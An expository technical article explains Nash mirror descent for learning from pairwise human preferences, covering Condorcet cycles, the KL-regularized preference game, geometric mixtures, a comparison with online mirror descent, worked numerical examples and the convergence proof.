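# Nash Mirror Descent (Nash-MD) and geometric-mixture regularization in Nash learning from human feedback

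## What problem does Nash-MD solve?

Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD) is an algorithm for training a language model on people's preferences between pairs of responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which was posted in December 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. A policy is a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. Nash-MD searches for a policy that does at least as well as any other when their responses are compared, after each policy is penalized for straying too far from the model that training started with.

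### Pairwise preferences and cycles

Developers usually collect human preferences by showing a rater a prompt and two responses and asking which response is better. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that these comparisons are often easier to gather and more reliable than absolute scores. Let P(y ≻ y') be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to y'. Then P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2.

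The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to human comparisons of responses. The reward model is a network that gives each response a single score. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which raters prefer response y to y' with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y') − r(y))), where r(y) is the score of y. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

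Giving each response a single score ranks the responses, but the preferences of a population of raters may not form a ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of rater score three responses as follows.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Every rater is consistent. Rater 1 ranks y3 above y1 above y2, rater 2 ranks y2 above y3 above y1, and rater 3 ranks y1 above y2 above y3. But raters 1 and 3 prefer y1 to y2, raters 2 and 3 prefer y2 to y3, and raters 1 and 2 prefer y3 to y1, so that

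P(y1 ≻ y2) = P(y2 ≻ y3) = P(y3 ≻ y1) = 2/3.

No scores can match these majorities, because they would have to satisfy r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1). Social choice theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. The example does not require any individual to hold cyclic preferences, and psychologists have long disputed whether individuals do.

A developer can still fit Bradley-Terry scores to this population. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the compared responses. The scores can therefore change with that distribution even if the raters stay the same. If the distribution is uniform, every average is 1/2 and the three scores are equal. If the pairs instead come from a model that produces y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the averages are about 0.533, 0.417 and 0.550. Then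 y3 gets the highest score, although two raters in three prefer y2 to it.

How often cycles occur is harder to say. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that, barring exact ties, scores can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. This applies to every kind of reward model, not only Bradley-Terry. In the paper's simulation, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produced a cycle. The paper also proved that when at least three raters rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so cycles become nearly certain as n grows. That result depends heavily on the rankings being random. It extends to raters who favour some responses over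 others, but only within fixed limits, which real raters may exceed because they agree almost unanimously that some responses are gibberish. A cycle may also be harmless if some response outside it beats all its members. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect cycles, but it is little help in estimating how many a given dataset contains.

Munos and colleagues drop the scores and learn P itself. Their preference model is a network that takes the prompt and both responses and outputs P(y ≻ y'). A developer can start with a language model, prompt it to choose between two answers, and then train it on the human comparisons as an ordinary classifier. Its outputs don't have to be consistent with any ranking of the responses. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the output is exactly the share of raters who prefer y, regardless of which policies generated the two responses. Munos and colleagues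 acknowledge that some dependence on the sampling remains when data is finite.

The extra freedom requires more computation, because the number of model calls needed to compare K responses with one another grows with K². *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this quadratic growth with a model that adds a cyclic term to an ordinary difference of rewards. In the three-rater example, the reward part of such a decomposition is zero, and the cyclic term represents all of the preferences.

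### The preference game

Preferences between responses extend to policies. Draw y from π and y' from π', and average the result:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y').

This is the win rate of π against π'. With many prompts one averages over those as well; the formulas here leave the prompt out. Munos and colleagues then look for the policy with the best worst case, the π that maximizes

min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

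This max-min objective describes a game between two players, where one chooses π and the other chooses π'. Each player's payoff is its policy's win rate against the other policy, so the two payoffs sum to 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent because the game is symmetric. Let v be the highest win rate the first player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player can hold the first to v. The second player has the same options and the same preference model, so the highest win rate it can guarantee is also v, which leaves the first player with 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

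In the three-rater cycle, the equilibrium is the uniform policy. Against it, each response ties with itself, wins two-thirds of the time against the response it beats, and wins one-third of the time against the response that beats it. Its average win rate is exactly 1/2, so no opponent can win more than half the time. A policy that always gives the same response loses two-thirds of the time to one of the others.

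The idea comes from research on dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Earlier work mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replaced this with what they called the von Neumann winner, a randomized choice that beats or ties every alternative. By the minimax theorem, a von Neumann winner always exists, and it coincides with the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Adding copies of an option does not affect the von Neumann winner's performance, but it can change the winner under simpler rules such as counting pairwise victories. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the language-model version directly to this work.

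Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects a divided population better than a reward does. They take three types of rater whose combined preferences form a cycle, and make one type slightly rarer than each of the others. The unregularized reward optimum puts all its probability on one response, and it jumps to another if the rare type becomes slightly more common than the others instead. The equilibrium keeps each response's probability close to one-third and changes smoothly. The contrast is weaker when RLHF includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, as it normally does, because its optimum then changes smoothly too. Liu and colleagues show that, barring ties, the equilibrium puts all its probability on a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, even if the remaining responses form a cycle.

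Maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can favor different policies even when Bradley-Terry fits perfectly, so cycles are not the only source of disagreement between the two objectives. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three responses y1, y2 and y3 have scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and the available policies must make y1 exactly twice as likely as y2. The highest average reward, about 0.73, comes from choosing y1 with probability 2/3 and y2 with probability 1/3. Always answering y3 earns only 0.69, yet it beats that mixture slightly more than half the time, in 50 of 99 comparisons.

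### The regularized game and its equilibrium

Nash-MD solves a modified version of this game. A preference model is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and a developer may want to stay near a model already known to be safe. Munos and colleagues therefore fix a reference policy μ, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts, and charge each player for departing from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

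KL(π, μ) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

which is the average, under π, of the log-ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the policies are equal and positive otherwise. In the regularized preference game, a player who chooses π against π' receives

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ),

where the regularization strength τ > 0 sets the price of departure. The last term credits the player with the opponent's penalty. The player cannot influence it, so it affects no decision, but it keeps the two payoffs summing to 1.

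This game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the KL penalty, a player's payoff would be linear in its own policy. The penalty makes it strictly concave, so a blend of two different policies has a higher payoff than the corresponding average of their payoffs. An equilibrium exists by the general minimax theorem because the payoff is concave in the player's own policy and convex in the opponent's.

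To show that the solution is unique, suppose two different policies π₁ and π₂ both solved the game. Each would guarantee a payoff of at least 1/2 against the other, and since the payoffs sum to 1, both would get exactly 1/2. π₁ and π₂ would therefore each get 1/2 against π₂, and a blend of the two would get more. But no policy can get more than 1/2 against a solution, so there cannot be two solutions. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, using a monotonicity condition in which the preference terms cancel and only KL divergences remain.

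Call the unique solution π*, the regularized equilibrium. Each player's best reply to it has an explicit form. With the opponent fixed at π*, the player maximizes

Σ_y π(y) P(y ≻ π*) − τ Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))

over policies whose probabilities sum to 1. Here P(y ≻ π*) is the win rate of the single response y against π*. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) equal to a common constant gives

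log π(y) = log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π*)/τ + constant.

At equilibrium the best reply to π* is π* itself, so

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ),

where ∝ means "equal up to the factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1". The equilibrium thus takes the reference policy and raises the probability of responses that do well against the equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe this equation, written in log-probabilities, as the fixed point that all algorithms of this family pursue. They call its solution the quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics; Tiapkin and colleagues call it a regularized von Neumann winner.

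The same calculation for RLHF gives an optimal policy proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), with the reward r in place of the win rate. This is an explicit solution because the reward is known in advance. In the preference game, π* appears on both sides of the equation because how good a response is depends on the opponent's policy.

Substituting a guess into the right-hand side and repeating with the result does not always work either. In the three-rater cycle with a uniform reference policy, the guesses spiral away from the equilibrium when τ is below about 0.096.

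A numerical case will serve for the rest of the discussion. Take the three-rater cycle, the reference policy μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over y1, y2 and y3, and τ = 0.25. The regularized equilibrium is approximately

π* = (0.646, 0.218, 0.136).

We can check this by computing each response's win rate against π*, which is 0.514 for y1, 0.415 for y2 and 0.571 for y3. Subtracting 1/2 from each win rate (which changes only the normalizing factor), dividing by τ and exponentiating gives multipliers of 1.056, 0.711 and 1.331. Multiplying μ by these gives 0.634, 0.213 and 0.133, and dividing by their sum, 0.980, gives π*.

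The equilibrium differs from the uniform solution of the original game because the reference policy μ pulls it toward y1. It no longer wins half the time against every opponent, since one that always answers y3 beats it in 57.1% of comparisons. But that opponent's KL divergence from μ is log 10, or about 2.303, so its penalty is 0.576, compared with 0.005 for π*. Its regularized payoff is about 0.001, while playing π* would give it 0.5. The regularized game's guarantee of one half applies to this payoff, not to the raw win rate.

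### Why the last policy has to be the good one

Game theorists have had methods for approximating equilibria since the 1950s, but many of them deliver the answer as an average. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, shows the difficulty. At every round each player finds the best reply to the uniform mixture of everything the opponent has played so far. Applied to preferences without the KL penalty, the rule is

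π_{t+1} = the policy that maximizes P(π ≻ π̄_t), where π̄_t = (π₁ + … + π_t)/t.

Suppose play in the three-rater cycle starts with y1, and ties go to the lower-numbered response. The best reply to y1 is y3, which the rule picks twice. It then picks y2 three times, y1 four times, and so on around the cycle, with each run one round longer than the last. After 28 rounds the average policy is (0.43, 0.32, 0.25), and after 5,050 rounds it is (0.340, 0.333, 0.327), close to the uniform equilibrium. But the current policy is still a single response, and another response still beats it two-thirds of the time.

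Fictitious play here has average-iterate convergence, meaning that the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property, in which the current policy approaches the equilibrium.

Even the average can converge slowly. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) constructed a game with ten options per player in which the distance from equilibrium shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), slower than the t^(−1/2) rate Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) extends the construction to games with exponents arbitrarily close to zero. In some games with many equilibria, the average never converges to one of them, according to *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026).

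Gradual updates alone do not solve the problem. Mirror descent, the family of methods that includes Nash-MD, shifts probability gradually toward responses that are currently winning instead of jumping to the best reply. In games of this kind, the average of its policies converges, but the policies themselves may circle the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved this for a closely related class of methods in continuous time in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017). They showed that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

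In a small game, an average policy is as good as a final one, because it is a short list of probabilities that a computer can update every round. A language model stores its probabilities implicitly, in billions of parameters, and averaging the parameters of several networks does not in general produce the average of their output distributions. To sample from the true average, a developer has to keep every past model and pick one at random to answer each prompt. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, so a thousand saved policies would take 14 terabytes. Only one model writes each answer, but all thousand must stay available. Fictitious play also needs them during training, since every new policy has to compete against samples from all its predecessors. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the storage and inference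 requirements prohibitive. Keeping fewer checkpoints would reduce the storage needed but make the average less accurate.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to make the average policy of one learning method the current policy of another. It suits games in which a player can write down and play the average exactly, which is difficult with a neural network. The paper also describes two established ways to make the last policy converge. Optimistic methods give extra weight to the most recent feedback, using it to predict the opponent's next move. Regularized methods add a penalty that draws play toward a single point, but that point is the equilibrium of the penalized game rather than the original game. The preference game with a KL penalty already has this regularized structure, and Nash-MD exploits it through the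 choice of opponent.

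## How does one Nash-MD step change the policy?

Each Nash-MD update first blends the current policy with the reference policy μ, then raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the blend. The second stage is a step of mirror descent, an optimization method that Nemirovski and Yudin described in 1983.

### Mirror descent

Suppose we have a policy ρ and a score g(y) for each response y, and we want a policy with a higher average score. Since the scores in a game change with the opponent, mirror descent moves only part of the way toward the top-scoring response. It picks the policy π that maximizes

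η Σ_y π(y) g(y) − D(π, ρ),

where D measures how far π is from ρ. The step size η determines how far the policy will move for a given gain in score.

The method depends heavily on the choice of D, as Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014) explains. If D is half the squared Euclidean distance, mirror descent reduces to the ordinary gradient method, which adds η g(y) to each coordinate and then moves to the nearest allowed point. This works badly for probabilities because adding a negative number to a small probability can make it negative. Using the KL divergence for D avoids this problem.

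To find the maximizer in that case, define

π⁺(y) = ρ(y) exp(η g(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ_y ρ(y) exp(η g(y)).

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

log Z − KL(π, π⁺).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest only at π = π⁺, so π⁺ is the unique maximizer. A mirror step therefore multiplies each probability by exp(η g(y)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Only differences between scores matter, because the rescaling cancels any constant added to all of them. If η = 1 and one response scores 0.2 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(0.2), or about 1.22.

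In log-probabilities, the same step is an addition:

log π⁺(y) = log ρ(y) + η g(y) + constant.

The method is called "mirror" descent because it maps probabilities to their logarithms, takes an ordinary gradient step there, and maps the result back. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) calls this special case exponentiated gradient descent, which is another common name for it. Such a step keeps positive probabilities positive and zero probabilities at zero.

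KL also gives a better error guarantee when there are many options. Bubeck considers a learner who minimizes a fixed convex function with bounded partial derivatives over distributions on n options. After t steps, the guaranteed error is of order √(log n / t) with KL and √(n / t) with Euclidean distance. For a million options, √(log n) is about 3.7, while √n is 1,000. A language model can produce far more than a million responses, so the difference is large. However, the KL guarantee applies to the average of the points visited and to a function that does not change, so it doesn't show that the last policy converges in a game.

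### The Nash-MD update

Let π_t be the policy after t updates. Munos and colleagues first form the geometric mixture of π_t and μ with weight ητ on μ. Calling it m_t,

m_t(y) = π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the sum of the numerators over all responses and ητ lies between 0 and 1. The logarithm of m_t(y) is a weighted average of log π_t(y) and log μ(y), plus a constant. Either a larger step or stronger regularization moves the mixture closer to μ.

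The algorithm then takes a mirror step from m_t:

π_{t+1} = the policy that maximizes η P(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π, m_t).

The win rate is linear in π, so this is the mirror-descent problem with ρ = m_t and g(y) = P(y ≻ m_t), and the solution is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m_t)).

Taking logarithms and substituting the definition of m_t gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ m_t) + constant.

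The step starts from the mixture and also uses it as the opponent that determines the scores. The maximized quantity has no separate penalty for moving away from μ, because starting from the mixture already provides one. With many prompts, the same update applies to each prompt separately.

Applying the formula repeatedly shows what the current policy remembers. If training starts at π_0 = μ and η stays fixed, then

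log π_t(y) = log μ(y) + η Σ_s (1 − ητ)^(t − 1 − s) P(y ≻ m_s) + constant,

with s running from 0 to t − 1. Each policy therefore contains a discounted total of every win rate measured so far. With ητ = 1/2, each measurement counts half as much as the one after it. As t grows, the weights, including the factor η, add up to 1/τ. The same factor multiplies the win rate in the formula for π*.

Because the current policy carries this total, Nash-MD needs only the current policy and μ, not an archive of old policies. Munos and colleagues compare the averaging of log-probabilities to Ruppert-Polyak averaging, a standard way to speed up noisy algorithms by averaging their successive outputs. In Nash-MD, the averaging also changes which opponent the policy faces, and therefore how the policy changes next.

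### Geometric and arithmetic mixtures

The more familiar arithmetic mixture, with weight β on μ, gives y the probability (1 − β) π(y) + β μ(y). Sampling from it only requires choosing μ with probability β and π otherwise, then generating the whole response with the chosen policy. The geometric mixture has no such shortcut, which makes it harder to sample from when the policies are language models.

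The arithmetic and geometric mixtures can differ greatly when the policies disagree. Suppose there are only two responses, and the current policy gives the first a probability of 0.5 while μ gives it 0.0001. With equal weights, the arithmetic mixture produces that response about 25% of the time and the geometric mixture about 1% of the time. With a weight of only 1/8 on μ, the figures are about 44% and 24%. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare the arithmetic mixture to a logical "or" and the geometric one to a logical "and". A response is likely under the arithmetic mixture if either policy gives it a high probability, but under the geometric mixture only if both give it a reasonably high probability. If either policy gives a response probability zero, so does the geometric mixture.

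As an opponent, then, the geometric mixture seldom gives responses that μ considers very unlikely, even if the current policy has come to favor them. Nash-MD has a more basic reason to use it, though, which comes from an identity that *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) lists among the classical results on combining distributions. In the notation used here, for any policy π,

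(1 − ητ) KL(π, π_t) + ητ KL(π, μ) = KL(π, m_t) − log Z_t.

This follows from writing each KL divergence as an average of log-ratios under π and taking their weighted sum. Because log Z_t doesn't depend on π, penalizing a policy for its distance from π_t and from μ, in these proportions, has the same effect as penalizing it for its distance from m_t. The mixture is also the policy that minimizes the weighted sum of the two divergences. The arithmetic mixture minimizes the weighted sum with the arguments reversed, KL(π_t, π) and KL(μ, π).

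A geometric mixture thus follows from the choice of penalty. The mirror-descent method in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* also produces one, because it penalizes moving away from both the reference policy and the current policy.

### Online mirror descent on the same game

The standard way to apply mirror descent to this game is online mirror descent (OMD), in which the policy improves against itself. Comparing the OMD and Nash-MD updates shows what is new in Nash-MD.

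At step t the opponent plays π_t, so the player wants to increase the regularized payoff P_τ(π ≻ π_t). This payoff is not linear in π, because it includes the penalty τ KL(π, μ). OMD replaces it with a linear approximation around the current policy. The derivative with respect to π(y), evaluated at π = π_t, is

P(y ≻ π_t) − τ log(π_t(y)/μ(y)) − τ.

The final τ is the same for every response, so it has no effect. Using the rest as the score g(y) in a mirror step from π_t gives

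π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) (μ(y)/π_t(y))^(ητ).

The powers of π_t and μ combine into π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) μ(y)^(ητ), which is the geometric mixture before rescaling. The OMD update is therefore

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

or, as a maximization,

π_{t+1} = the policy that maximizes η P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π, m_t).

OMD and Nash-MD have the same KL term and differ only in the opponent. OMD scores responses against the current policy π_t, while Nash-MD scores them against the geometric mixture m_t, which both algorithms use as the starting point of each step. An earlier algorithm for games with hidden information, also by Munos and others (2020), changed the opponent too, with each player taking a mirror step against an improved version of its opponent.

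The linear approximation makes little difference here. If the player keeps the exact penalty τ KL(π, μ) and adds a second penalty, KL(π, π_t)/η, for moving away from π_t, the result is again the OMD update, but with the smaller step size η/(1 + ητ).

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the two updates side by side in a form that is easy to interpret. Let b(q) be the best reply to an opponent q in the regularized game, which is the policy proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ q)/τ). Both updates can then be written as

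log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log b(q)(y) + constant,

with q = π_t for OMD and q = m_t for Nash-MD. In log-probabilities, each algorithm moves a fraction ητ of the way from the current policy to a best reply.

The extreme case ητ = 1 shows how much the opponent can matter. Each OMD step then goes all the way to the best reply to the current policy, and repeating this substitution can spiral away from the equilibrium when τ is small. In Nash-MD, ητ = 1 makes the mixture equal to μ, so the first step goes to the best reply to μ from any starting policy. The policy then stays there, so it doesn't spiral, but it generally doesn't reach the equilibrium.

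For small steps, the two algorithms nearly coincide. The distance between m_t and π_t is then roughly proportional to ητ, and so is the difference between the win rates against them. Since the update multiplies win rates by η, the resulting log-probabilities differ by an amount of order η²τ per step. With a constant step size, however, OMD's fixed point is exactly π*, whereas Nash-MD's is usually slightly off, which is why Nash-MD's convergence theorem uses shrinking steps.

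OMD is also a viable option for language models. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) uses it to build a training method for the same regularized game, starting from the reference policy.

### A worked step

The running example has the three-rater cycle, μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and τ = 0.25. Let the current policy be π = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which gives y3 far more probability than the equilibrium does. Let η = 2, so that ητ = 1/2 and the mixture weights π and μ equally.

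With equal weights, the geometric mixture is proportional to the square root of π(y)μ(y). The three square roots are 0.346, 0.300 and 0.224, and dividing them by their sum, 0.870, gives m = (0.398, 0.345, 0.257). The arithmetic mixture would be (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Both π and μ give y2 a probability of 0.3, but the geometric mixture gives it 0.345 because it lowers the combined share of the responses on which the policies disagree, and rescaling raises y2's share.

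In this cycle, y1 beats y2 and loses to y3, each with probability 2/3, so its win rate against any policy q is 1/2 + (q(y2) − q(y3))/6. Shifting the indices around the cycle gives the formulas for y2 and y3. Against the mixture, y1 wins 51.5% of the time, y2 47.6% and y3 50.9%. Against π, y2 does best instead, at 55.0%, because π produces y3 half the time and y2 usually beats y3.

Both algorithms now multiply the mixture by exp(2 × win rate) and rescale, each using the win rates against its own opponent.

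| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy μ | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Current policy π | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Geometric mixture m | 0.398 | 0.345 | 0.257 |
| Win rate against m | 0.515 | 0.476 | 0.509 |
| Win rate against π | 0.467 | 0.550 | 0.483 |
| After one Nash-MD step | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.261 |
| After one OMD step | 0.372 | 0.380 | 0.248 |
| Equilibrium π* | 0.646 | 0.218 | 0.136 |

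Nash-MD makes y1 the most likely response, as it is at the equilibrium. OMD makes y2 slightly more likely than y1, although y2 is only about a third as likely as y1 at the equilibrium.

We measure distance from the equilibrium with KL(π*, ·), the divergence that Munos and colleagues bound in their convergence theorem. It is 0.512 for the current policy, 0.116 after the Nash-MD step and 0.155 after the OMD step. Most of the improvement comes from the mixture, which already has a divergence of 0.127 before either algorithm applies win rates. In this example μ is much closer to the equilibrium than π is, so moving toward μ helps. Applying Nash-MD's win rates to the mixture then reduces the divergence slightly, while applying OMD's increases it.

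This happens because π* has a raw win rate of 50.6% against the mixture but only 48.7% against π. Shifting probability toward responses that beat π therefore favors y2, which the equilibrium uses sparingly. y2 looks attractive because π temporarily puts too much probability on y3, and the mixture has already removed much of that excess.

We can't draw general conclusions about the two algorithms from one step. If the current policy is instead (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), with everything else unchanged, the divergence starts at 0.079 and OMD does slightly better, reducing it to 0.022, compared with 0.024 for Nash-MD.

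## Why does Nash-MD converge, and what does the theorem guarantee?

Munos and colleagues prove that the current Nash-MD policy, and not only the average of all past policies, approaches the regularized equilibrium π*. Their Theorem 1 tracks the divergence KL(π*, π_t). Let η_t be the step size of update t, with η_tτ at most 1. Every update then satisfies

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_tτ) KL(π*, π_t) + 2η_t².

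The first term shrinks the divergence by a fraction η_tτ, and the second allows for an error of at most 2η_t². A smaller step makes less progress but has a much smaller error, so the steps should shrink over time. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the policy after T updates satisfies

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The same bound holds for many prompts if KL stands for the average divergence over prompts.

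### The proof

Each update blends π_t with μ and then takes a mirror step. The proof bounds the divergence from π* after each of these two stages. We write η for η_t.

For the blending stage, recall that every policy π satisfies

KL(π, m_t) = (1 − ητ) KL(π, π_t) + ητ KL(π, μ) + log Z_t.

Setting π = m_t makes the left side zero, which gives the value of the last term:

log Z_t = −(1 − ητ) KL(m_t, π_t) − ητ KL(m_t, μ).

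Now set π = π* in the identity, substitute this value, and drop the term containing KL(m_t, π_t), which can only reduce the total. The result is

KL(π*, m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + ητ [KL(π*, μ) − KL(m_t, μ)].

Munos and colleagues obtain the same inequality from Jensen's inequality.

For the mirror step, π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m_t)). Taking logarithms and averaging under π* gives

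KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = KL(π*, m_t) − η P(π* ≻ m_t) + log Σ_y m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m_t)).

If every response had the same win rate against m_t, the final logarithm would equal η times the average win rate. That average is P(m_t ≻ m_t) = 1/2. Win rates do vary, but a general lemma on mirror descent shows that the variation adds at most 2η². Hence

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*, m_t) + η [1/2 − P(π* ≻ m_t)] + 2η².

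Combining the two inequalities gives the central line of the proof:

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + η [1/2 − P(π* ≻ m_t) + τ KL(π*, μ) − τ KL(m_t, μ)] + 2η².

Because Nash-MD plays against the mixture m_t, the term τ KL(m_t, μ) from the blending stage matches the term that the regularized game adds to π*'s payoff against m_t. The bracket therefore equals 1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ m_t). Since π*'s payoff in the regularized game is at least 1/2 against every opponent, the bracket is never positive, and dropping it leaves the inequality in the theorem.

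If the opponent were π_t, as in OMD, the same calculation would leave P_τ(m_t ≻ π_t) − P_τ(π* ≻ π_t) in the bracket. This difference can be positive because the mixture may do better than π* against a particular opponent.

It remains to insert the step sizes. At t = 0 the schedule gives η₀τ = 1, so the starting policy drops out and KL(π*, π_1) is at most 2/τ², which is within the claimed 4/τ². Suppose the claim holds for some t ≥ 1. Then

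KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (t/(t + 2)) · 8/(τ²(t + 1)) + 8/(τ²(t + 2)²).

The second term is at most 1/(t + 2) times 8/(τ²(t + 1)), so the total is at most (t + 1)/(t + 2) times the same quantity. That product equals 8/(τ²(t + 2)), which is the claim for t + 1.

The theorem's bound is very loose in the running example. With π_t = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), η = 2 and τ = 0.25, the divergence starts at 0.512, and the factor 1 − ητ halves it to 0.256. The equilibrium's advantage over the mixture subtracts another 0.065, and the term with KL(m_t, π_t) subtracts 0.076. The variation in win rates adds only about 0.001, so the new divergence is 0.116. The theorem's bound omits both subtractions and uses 2η² = 8 for the variation.

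### How large the bound is

Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate easily removes much of this slack and leaves the update unchanged. The lemma's error term depends on the largest absolute score, and the subtraction lowers the upper limit on that score from 1 to 1/2. This reduces the error term from 2η² to η²/2 and the constant in the final bound from 8 to 2.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random variables, does better still. It depends only on the distance between the highest and lowest scores, and it bounds the contribution of the variation by η²/8. The same induction then gives

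KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 1/(2τ²(T + 1)).

Suppose we want the divergence to be at most 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that π_T and π* assign to any set of responses then differ by at most √(0.01/2), or about 7 percentage points. Their raw win rates against any opponent also differ by at most this much. The table gives the number of updates that guarantees this accuracy at τ = 0.25, as in the running example, and at τ = 0.008, which is closer to the values used with language models.

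| Error term | Final bound | Updates at τ = 0.25 | Updates at τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2η² (original theorem) | 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | 12,800 | 12.5 million |
| η²/2 (win rates centred at 1/2) | 2/(τ²(T + 1)) | 3,200 | 3.1 million |
| η²/8 (Hoeffding's lemma) | 1/(2τ²(T + 1)) | 800 | 780,000 |

The original bound is 128/(T + 1) at τ = 0.25 and 125,000/(T + 1) at τ = 0.008. Since the equilibrium π* earns at least 1/2 against the reference policy μ in the regularized game, τ KL(π*, μ) is at most P(π* ≻ μ) − 1/2. P(π* ≻ μ) is at most 1, so KL(π*, μ) is at most 1/(2τ), which is 2 at τ = 0.25 and 62.5 at τ = 0.008. This limit holds before any training, and the theorem's bound falls below it only after about 16/τ updates, or 64 and 2,000 respectively.

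Nash-MD can converge much faster than the bound guarantees. In the running example, the reference policy is at a divergence of only 0.020 from π*. The original bound falls to that value only after about 6,400 updates, but the first update under the theorem's schedule lowers the actual divergence to 0.0016. The bound is loose here because it must hold for every possible preference model, including those with stronger preferences than this example, where no response beats another more than two-thirds of the time.

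The bound contains neither the number of possible responses nor μ_min, the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives any response. For a language model, a bound that grew quickly with the number of responses or with 1/μ_min would be of little use.

### A constant step size

In practice it is simpler to keep η fixed. Repeated use of the theorem's inequality then gives

KL(π*, π_t) ≤ (1 − ητ)^t KL(π*, π_0) + 2η/τ.

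The first term decays geometrically to zero, but the second remains however long training continues. Using Hoeffding's lemma reduces the second term by a factor of 16, to η/(8τ), but does not eliminate it.

The floor is not just an artifact of the proof, because constant-step Nash-MD usually settles on a policy other than π*. To find it, set π_{t+1} = π_t = π in the update:

log π(y) = (1 − ητ) log π(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ m) + constant,

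where m is the geometric mixture of π and μ. Moving the log π terms to one side and dividing by ητ gives

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ).

This policy is the best response to its own mixture with μ. The same calculation for OMD uses π in place of m and gives the equation for π*.

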